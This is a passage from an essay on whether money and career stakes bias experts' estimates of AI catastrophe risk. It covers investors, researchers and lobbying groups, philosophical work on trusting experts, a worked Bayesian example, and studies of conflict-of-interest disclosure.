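In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote that experts on AI risk "are paid to be doomers" and that people should treat their statements accordingly. His stake is far bigger than theirs, because his firm could lose billions of dollars if people believed the experts and governments restricted AI.

Judging by his record, his optimism still seems more likely to have led him into investing than to have come from it. He helped create one of the first popular web browsers in the 1990s and has been optimistic about technology ever since. People with that outlook tend to become technology investors, just as people who worry about extinction tend to become safety researchers, so both groups can truthfully say they held their views before anyone paid them.

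The evidence about Yann LeCun is less clear. He worked for Facebook, now Meta, from 2013 until he left to found his own AI company, and his estimate stayed close to zero throughout. Because he went from one AI company to another, he kept a stake in low estimates, so his departure can't show whether losing that stake would have changed his estimate. His company is also built on his view that today's language models are a dead end, so it would benefit if investors agreed.

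Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who called the stories of doom unfalsifiable, does better on the test of timing. He was publishing objections to parts of Yudkowsky's argument in 2023, about two years before he co-founded Mechanize, so those objections did not come from his work there. The company may have made him less open to counterarguments since then.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who also has a large stake in AI, puts the risk at 10–30%. Financial stakes don't seem to push estimates consistently up or down, since Musk's and Amodei's are high and LeCun's is low.

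Political groups are different because they hire people to make their donors' case, so their statements are hardly evidence of what anyone would think without the money. Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. The same caution applies to groups on the other side, such as Public First Action, which supports AI safety laws. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, so AI companies and their leaders are now funding both campaigns.

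### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people are suspicious when companies warn about a product while selling it. Some think warnings that AI could kill everyone may help sell it by making it sound powerful enough to be useful in any office. Others think talk of extinction may draw attention away from problems such as plagiarism and water use, or may frighten governments into passing rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow.

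Alexander thinks all of these theories are clearly false. He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that Amodei and others gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wanted customers' trust would not normally tell them that its product might kill them. Warnings also encourage governments to impose limits that cost money, and can lead staff like Coxon to leave.

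His evidence rules out the idea that AI companies invented the danger, but it is less conclusive about why the warnings continue. A belief can be sincere and still be good for business. Suppose a hundred talented researchers had wanted to start AI companies in 2020. Investors would probably have preferred those who thought AI would transform the world, and many of the best engineers would have preferred those who promised to be careful. A founder who sincerely believed that AI was immensely powerful and dangerous could have appealed to both groups. The market would therefore have favored founders with that belief, even if nobody was faking it.

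This reply also suggests looking at each of a company's claims separately. Amodei has feared superintelligence since at least 2013. In 2017 he hoped that AI companies would cooperate, and Page Hedley, an adviser he hired, suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. The claim that a careful company should compete at the frontier is much more profitable than the fear or the hope for cooperation, and it became important to him only when he had his own company. His early fear therefore gives little support to the claim that helps Anthropic most.

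Alexander could answer that Amodei has now called on companies to coordinate and slow down. A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's growth somewhat, but if it applied to everyone, it would also stop rivals from catching up. The warning would be more clearly against the company's interests if Anthropic offered to give up its lead.

In the month Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He had been saying similar things for nearly a decade, through several changes of employer, so his present position explains very little about his warnings. A cynic could still say that this one advertises OpenAI's products, or that it protects his reputation among safety researchers.

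### How large the effect could be

People with more to gain from the danger are more worried about it, as we would expect if stakes were the main cause of high estimates, but this pattern holds only up to a point.

| Group | Main stake | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A reputation for accuracy | 0.38%, extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Mixed | 3%, extinction by 2100 |
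| AI researchers, 2023 | Mostly in AI progress | 5%, doom |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Often work or friends in the field | 25% at first, existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| Audience at Harvard | Probably little | 40–60%, doom |

The rows are based on different questions, so small differences between them mean nothing. But the group with the highest median had little to gain from a high estimate, so selection can evidently produce very large differences without a financial incentive.

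The lawsuit and the drug studies still give good reason to expect that incentives also affect the estimates, and nothing in the evidence about AI rules this out. A reasonable guess is that a typical stake changes the odds a person gives by a factor of no more than about two. That is roughly how much the odds of a favourable drug study change when the share of favourable studies rises from a half to two thirds. The comparison is loose, since a share of favourable studies is different from a probability of doom, but nobody has produced evidence of a much larger effect.

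Suppose stakes had doubled the odds given by the concerned experts in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, and halved the odds given by the sceptics. Without them, the concerned group's final median of 20% would have been about 11%, and the sceptics' 0.12% would have been about 0.24%. The concerned group's median would still have been about 46 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times in the actual study.

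Stakes may have a bigger effect on the few people whose income and fame rest on a single prediction, and they probably affect what people choose to publicise more than the numbers they give. Yudkowsky is the obvious example. But halving his odds to correct for this would lower an estimate of 95% only to about 90%, and he already believed in the danger when he was earning $80,000 a year. If he is badly wrong about AI doom, the cause is probably a flaw in his argument rather than the influence of his salary.

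## Whether outsiders should discount an interested estimate

Few people who hear that Yudkowsky puts the risk of AI doom above 95% will study his argument closely enough to find a flaw in it. Most have to decide how much to trust his estimate, knowing that he earns his living by warning about the danger. They face the same problem when an investor in AI tells them the danger is imaginary.

### The charge and the reply

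The best-known attack on people who make a living from warnings about AI doom is Marc Andreessen's remark that they "are paid to be doomers". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) told readers to process their statements "appropriately" and compared the campaign for AI laws to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers got rich from it by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thought the bootleggers of AI were company heads who want rules that keep out new competitors, and that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger too.

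The strongest form of the charge is that people in these jobs would call the risk high whether or not it was, even without lying. If that's true, a listener learns nothing about the risk from hearing them call it high.

David Sacks extended the charge to the whole public debate. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors and the groups they fund. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise. He added that if some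 wealthy people think a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in it, has a more believable account of how people come to exaggerate. In a letter to readers, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he says that raising alarm can attract attention, impress investors, burden competitors with regulation and create customers for anyone who sells help with the new rules. Ng says he has seen people start with mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist over time. They may also feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before.

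Ng admits that nobody can easily tell what motivates a particular person, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. Andreessen also concedes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". He then argues that AI will never want to kill anyone, because it is not alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a danger can be real whether or not people profit from discussing it. They agree that the profits are slight evidence about how far to trust company heads. They point out that in 2015 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By their account, he did not mention it when he listed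 AI's risks for Congress in 2023.

Yet the same page also cites the alarm of a Nobel laureate, the world's most cited living scientist and hundreds of researchers. If Yudkowsky and Soares offer other people's alarm as evidence, readers can fairly ask what those people stand to gain.

### Arguments and testimony

Both sides are partly right, because a warning can contain an argument, testimony or both. Listeners can check an argument's reasons for themselves, but with testimony they have only the speaker's belief to go on.

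A locksmith who tells you that your lock is broken may want to sell you a new one. But if you lock the door and it still opens, the lock is broken regardless of his motive. If he tells you that burglars will probably come within a year, you have only his word for it, so it is sensible to take his interest in selling locks into account.

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the *ad hominem* fallacy. Anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six probabilities and get about 5%, and his employer doesn't affect the result. But his figure of 40% for the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power is a judgement. Readers who cannot assess his reasons for it have to decide whether to trust him, and for them it matters that he worked for a grantmaker that funded research on the danger.

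When someone gives a P(doom) without reasons, listeners have to rely almost entirely on the speaker's word, so the speaker's interests are relevant. Those interests also matter somewhat when the speaker gives arguments, because someone can offer only sound reasons and still leave out all those that favour the other side. Listeners can correct for that by reading the other side's best case, which is usually easier than working out the speaker's motives.

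### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Many listeners cannot judge the arguments even after hearing both sides. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how such listeners can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

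A listener who can't follow an argument in detail may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman thinks this can be a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a skilled debater can imitate it. The sign is little help in the debate over AI doom, because both sides have had years of practice answering objections. The two groups Rosenberg and colleagues brought together understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

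Agreement among experts is more useful. About 40% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance, so the worry is not limited to people with jobs in AI safety. However, these researchers are experts on building AI, and it is unclear who, if anyone, is an expert on whether AI would take over the world. Credentials have the same limitation. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, but LeCun thinks the other two are badly wrong about the danger.

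Goldman begins with the common-sense rule that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, we should trust the other. He cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. He is more concerned about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money might all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and outsiders would struggle to notice because every expert they consulted would do it. This is a better version of Sacks's complaint because it doesn't require a conspiracy. It applies equally to an industry whose companies all need investors to be optimistic.

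Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an expert can check the calculation now, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe can see whether it was right. Predictions of AI doom are especially hard to test this way. Nobody will be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, and survival until 2040 will hardly count against a forecaster who put the risk at 5%.

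Predictions about what AI will be able to do are easier to check than doom estimates. In the 2022 tournament, though, the forecasters who did well on the early questions were not clearly more or less afraid of doom. A stall would give outsiders many more results to check, because confident predictions of superintelligence by the early 2030s would visibly fail.

### When every expert wants something

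Outsiders can choose an expert with no reason to mislead them only if such an expert exists. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that we mostly depend on experts who have aims of their own. The mechanic wants to sell a repair, the politician wants a vote and the scientist wants a grant. Experts who don't need money may want fame, or may want to persuade us. Learning that an expert has an interest does little good, because we knew that already.

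Guerrero would completely ignore a statement only if the speaker made it purely for money and whoever paid for it would want it made whether or not it was true. A political advertisement can come close to that. The evidence about people who worried about AI risk before there was money in it suggests that most safety researchers' statements are well short of this case.

He also separates four questions that people often confuse: whether someone is an expert at all, whether they are more expert than the person who disagrees, whether they believe what they are saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Kokotajlo risked $2 million to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he believes what he says but doesn't help answer the other three questions.

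People can sometimes arrange for experts to suffer if they are wrong. Guerrero mentions the officials who prepared China Southern Airlines for the Year 2000 problem and were flying on one of its planes as the year began. AI doom would harm everyone, including those who say AI is safe, but this shared risk has not made people agree.

Bets are difficult too, because nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. For Yudkowsky this is at worst a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so even this bet shows little about how confident he is.

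In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Neil Levy doubts that laypeople can apply any of Goldman's tests well enough to settle a serious dispute. He argues that each test leads back to questions that only experts can answer. For example, agreement between experts means little unless they reached their views independently, but good scientists constantly rely on one another, and it takes knowledge of a field to say how much reliance is too much. On track records, Levy remarks that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now", since disputes that an easily checked record can settle don't last long.

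Levy is just as doubtful that laypeople can judge experts by their interests. Climate scientists accuse sceptics of taking money from industry, and sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants. Levy has no doubt that the scientists are right, but he thinks a person who really didn't know whom to trust could not tell which side's incentives had distorted its claims more. Philosophers use the term epistemic trespassing for experts pronouncing on subjects outside their own field, and they regard the results as unreliable. Levy thinks laypeople who judge between experts are doing something similar with even less knowledge.

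In his view, people use the tests to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will be impressed that Hinton and Bengio are professors, while someone who trusts entrepreneurs will be impressed that Andreessen helped create a popular web browser. Each will be more suspicious of the other side's money.

This is a good reason not to expect Goldman's tests to show who is right about AI doom. But an outsider can have the more modest aim of deciding how far to change their mind when someone with a stake gives an estimate.

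### How much a stake weakens an estimate

Suppose the risk of doom is either high or low, and an invented newspaper reader, Leila, thinks there is a 10% chance that it is high. She then hears from an expert with no stake in the question. If the risk is high, this expert has an 80% chance of saying "high". If it is low, the expert has a 20% chance of saying so by mistake. After hearing the expert say "high", Leila should put the chance that the risk is high at

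(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31,

or 31%.

Now suppose the expert's job depends on the danger. This expert says "high" 95% of the time if the risk is high and 60% of the time if it is low. After hearing "high" from this expert instead, Leila gets

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15,

or 15%. An investor in AI might be biased to the same degree in the opposite direction, and say "high" 40% of the time if the risk is high and 5% of the time if it is low.

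| Who speaks | Leila's new figure if they say "high" | Leila's new figure if they say "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 31% | 2.7% |
| Expert who gains from high estimates | 15% | 1.4% |
| Expert who gains from low estimates | 47% | 6.6% |

A job in AI safety gives a researcher a stake in the answer, which makes their warning weaker evidence that the risk is high but doesn't make it evidence that AI is safe. Leila still raises her estimate from 10% when someone in AI safety tells her the risk is high. For her to lower it, that person would have to be more likely to say "high" when the risk was low than when it was high, and a salary doesn't have that effect.

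Statements against a person's interest deserve extra weight. If a safety researcher says the risk is low, Leila's figure falls to 1.4%, about half what it would be if someone with no stake had said the same. If an investor in AI says the risk is high, the figure rises to 47%. But few real people fit into just one of these categories. Hubinger, for example, works on safety at a company that sells AI.

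Some of the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their estimates, and the group named events that would make it lower them much further, so those participants were not simply repeating what their jobs required. For Andreessen's charge to be true in its strongest form, safety researchers would have to be just as likely to say "high" when the risk was low as when it was high. Leila would then stay at 10% whatever they told her.

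Levy's objection applies to the size of the discount. Leila knows which way to correct for the stake, but I invented the 60%, and she has no good way to find the right figure. At 30%, the safety researcher's warning would raise her estimate to 26%, and at 90% it would raise it only to 10.5%.

### Ten people with one funder

Suppose one interested expert says "high", and this takes Leila from 10% to 15%. If ten such experts said "high" and each had reached that view independently, she should go up to 92%. But if nine of them were repeating the first, she should stay at 15%.

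Goldman proves the general point with the same kind of calculation. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. The same is true of followers who copy him only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as they are just as likely to copy him when he is wrong as when he is right. A second opinion therefore adds evidence only if the second person might have noticed the first one's mistake.

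Ten researchers with one funder may all be in the field because the same few grantmakers liked their views, even if none of the ten follows a guru. If so, Leila would mainly be learning what those grantmakers think. She would have the same problem with ten employees of one AI company who all call the danger negligible, because the company may have hired people who were comfortable with what it was building.

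A shared funder doesn't make everyone agree. Moskovitz has funded both Carlsmith's report, which arrived at 5%, and MIRI, whose founder says over 95%. Goldman allows that a researcher who listens to a colleague's reasons, looks hard for faults in them and then agrees can still count as an additional source of evidence. Rohin Shah did even better by writing down his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's.

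Guerrero adds that agreement is more convincing when the experts have different incentives. A view shared by academics, company staff and people outside the field therefore deserves more weight than the same view from ten nonprofits funded by the same donor.

### "You only believe that because you work there"

Philosophers have a more general version of Andreessen's charge. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied philosophy at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept a distinction about meaning that those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject. He realised uneasily that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Should that have made him less confident in the distinction?

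Roger White argued in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) that learning what caused a belief is seldom enough to undermine it. When the belief is undermined, it is usually because people learn something else at the same time, such as that equally capable people disagree with them or that their way of forming beliefs is unreliable. Katia Vavova argued in "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) that people should lose confidence only to the extent that the discovery gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

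So it matters what kind of cause led to the belief. Suppose a researcher first heard about AI risk in a chance conversation at university. The arguments she heard may still have been good, and she can check them. If she has since spent ten years in a job that assumes the danger is real, the lawsuit experiment and the drug studies give her some independent reason to expect error. She should lower her confidence somewhat, but she has no reason to abandon the belief.

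Critics can't dismiss the safety researcher's estimate just by pointing to her salary, because their own interests can shape their views too. An investor may think AI is safe partly because he would lose money if it were not. If Leila hears "high" from the researcher and "low" from the investor, the two statements cancel out and she is back at 10%, because I gave the speakers equal and opposite biases. Listening only to the researcher would put her at 15%, and listening only to the investor would put her at 6.6%. People who look for bias on only one side can therefore talk themselves into either view.

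Real biases may not be equal, and Leila can't measure them. But when everyone with an opinion has a stake and holds the view you would expect from someone with that stake, their opinions should influence her very little. She would do better to study their arguments. She also has her own stakes. She wants to live, her pension fund probably owns AI shares, and she may be afraid that AI will take her job.

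### Why disclosure is not enough

People with a conflict of interest often declare it and leave listeners to make allowances. Ng, for example, tells his readers that he strongly favours the AI community and open source. But in one well-known experiment, disclosure made things worse.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part, and the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. The estimators saw the jars only from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. Advisers could inspect the jars closely and then suggested values to the estimators. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate and others more when the estimator's answer was high. They told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

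*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported that people generally did not discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed, and estimators who knew about it gave higher estimates than those who did not.

Suppose a biased adviser adds $3 to an honest suggestion when the listener doesn't know about the bias, but adds $7 when the listener does. If the listener who knows subtracts $2, the final answer is $5 too high instead of $3.

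*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) further tests the researchers' two explanations for why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel that, having given fair warning, they are morally free to push harder. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) describes people who trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it. A patient who refuses an operation after the surgeon has mentioned being paid for it may seem to be accusing the surgeon of greed. A newspaper reader is under less pressure, because she can ignore a forecaster without offending anyone.

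These findings do not show that disclosure always backfires. The researchers warned against generalising from their result, according to Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm. But they think the experiments in which disclosure helped often made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. The biases that matter in AI are usually subtler. However, a forecaster whose old estimates anyone can look up has more to lose by exaggerating than a student in the coin jar experiment.

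Moore concluded that people should try harder to remove conflicts of interest rather than only disclose them. That would be difficult in AI safety, where the largest donors own AI shares and most experts work for AI companies or for groups those donors fund. As long as that is so, readers should treat a disclosure as a reminder to discount the estimate themselves, probably by more than they would consider polite.

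### What to ask

Levy's objection is weakest against questions that take no technical knowledge to ask. Five such questions would help a reader assess almost any published estimate, and they work equally well on people who think the risk is high and people who think it is low.

| Subject | To someone with a high estimate | To someone with a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Condition and date | Is this the risk if somebody builds superintelligence, or the risk by a certain year? | Is it low because superintelligence would be safe, or because nobody will build it soon? |
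| Reasons | Which step of the argument are you least sure of? | Which step fails, and why? |
| Stake | What would you lose if people stopped worrying? | What would you lose if governments imposed strict limits? |
| Track record | What did you expect AI to be able to do by now? | What did you expect AI to be able to do by now? |
| Changing your mind | What would a ten-year stall do to your number? | What would ten more years of fast progress do to your number? |

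A track record includes honesty as well as accuracy. Guerrero suggests checking whether experts have misrepresented their opponents, cherry-picked data or repeated a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Some of these checks take only a few minutes. When the writer Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay, he followed a link from a passage about people who are paid to attack AI. By his account, it led to work by Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

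Andreessen's essay fails another of his own tests. He fairly asks people who fear AI doom what would falsify their hypothesis. But he is certain that AI will no more come alive and want things than a toaster will, and he doesn't name anything a machine could do that would change his mind. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported that the essay came out on the website of Andreessen's own investment firm, which is relevant to readers who weigh statements by who makes them.

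The question about a ten-year stall is especially useful because it separates the two kinds of estimate. A good answer from Maria, who gives a 5% chance of doom by 2040, would be that the figure would fall below 1% if AI did not improve until 2036, because only four years would remain to build superintelligence. She could add that her conditional estimate of 20% would stay the same unless safety research had made progress. Someone who said their 2040 estimate would not change would have to explain why, perhaps by describing how existing AI could cause doom. If they couldn't, a listener should suspect that the estimate has little to do with what AI can do.

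The answer can also show how closely a person's work depends on the number. A campaigner might say that a stall would cut the risk by 2050 from 30% to 5%, and that 5% would still justify the campaign. Donors could ask why the campaign needs as much money at 5% as at 30%. An AI company might say that the risk is too low to justify safety laws now and that ten years of rapid progress would not change its view, in which case legislators could reasonably ask whether anything would.

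Journalists should ask these questions now and print the answers alongside the estimate, because by 2036 anyone could easily claim to have expected whatever happened.
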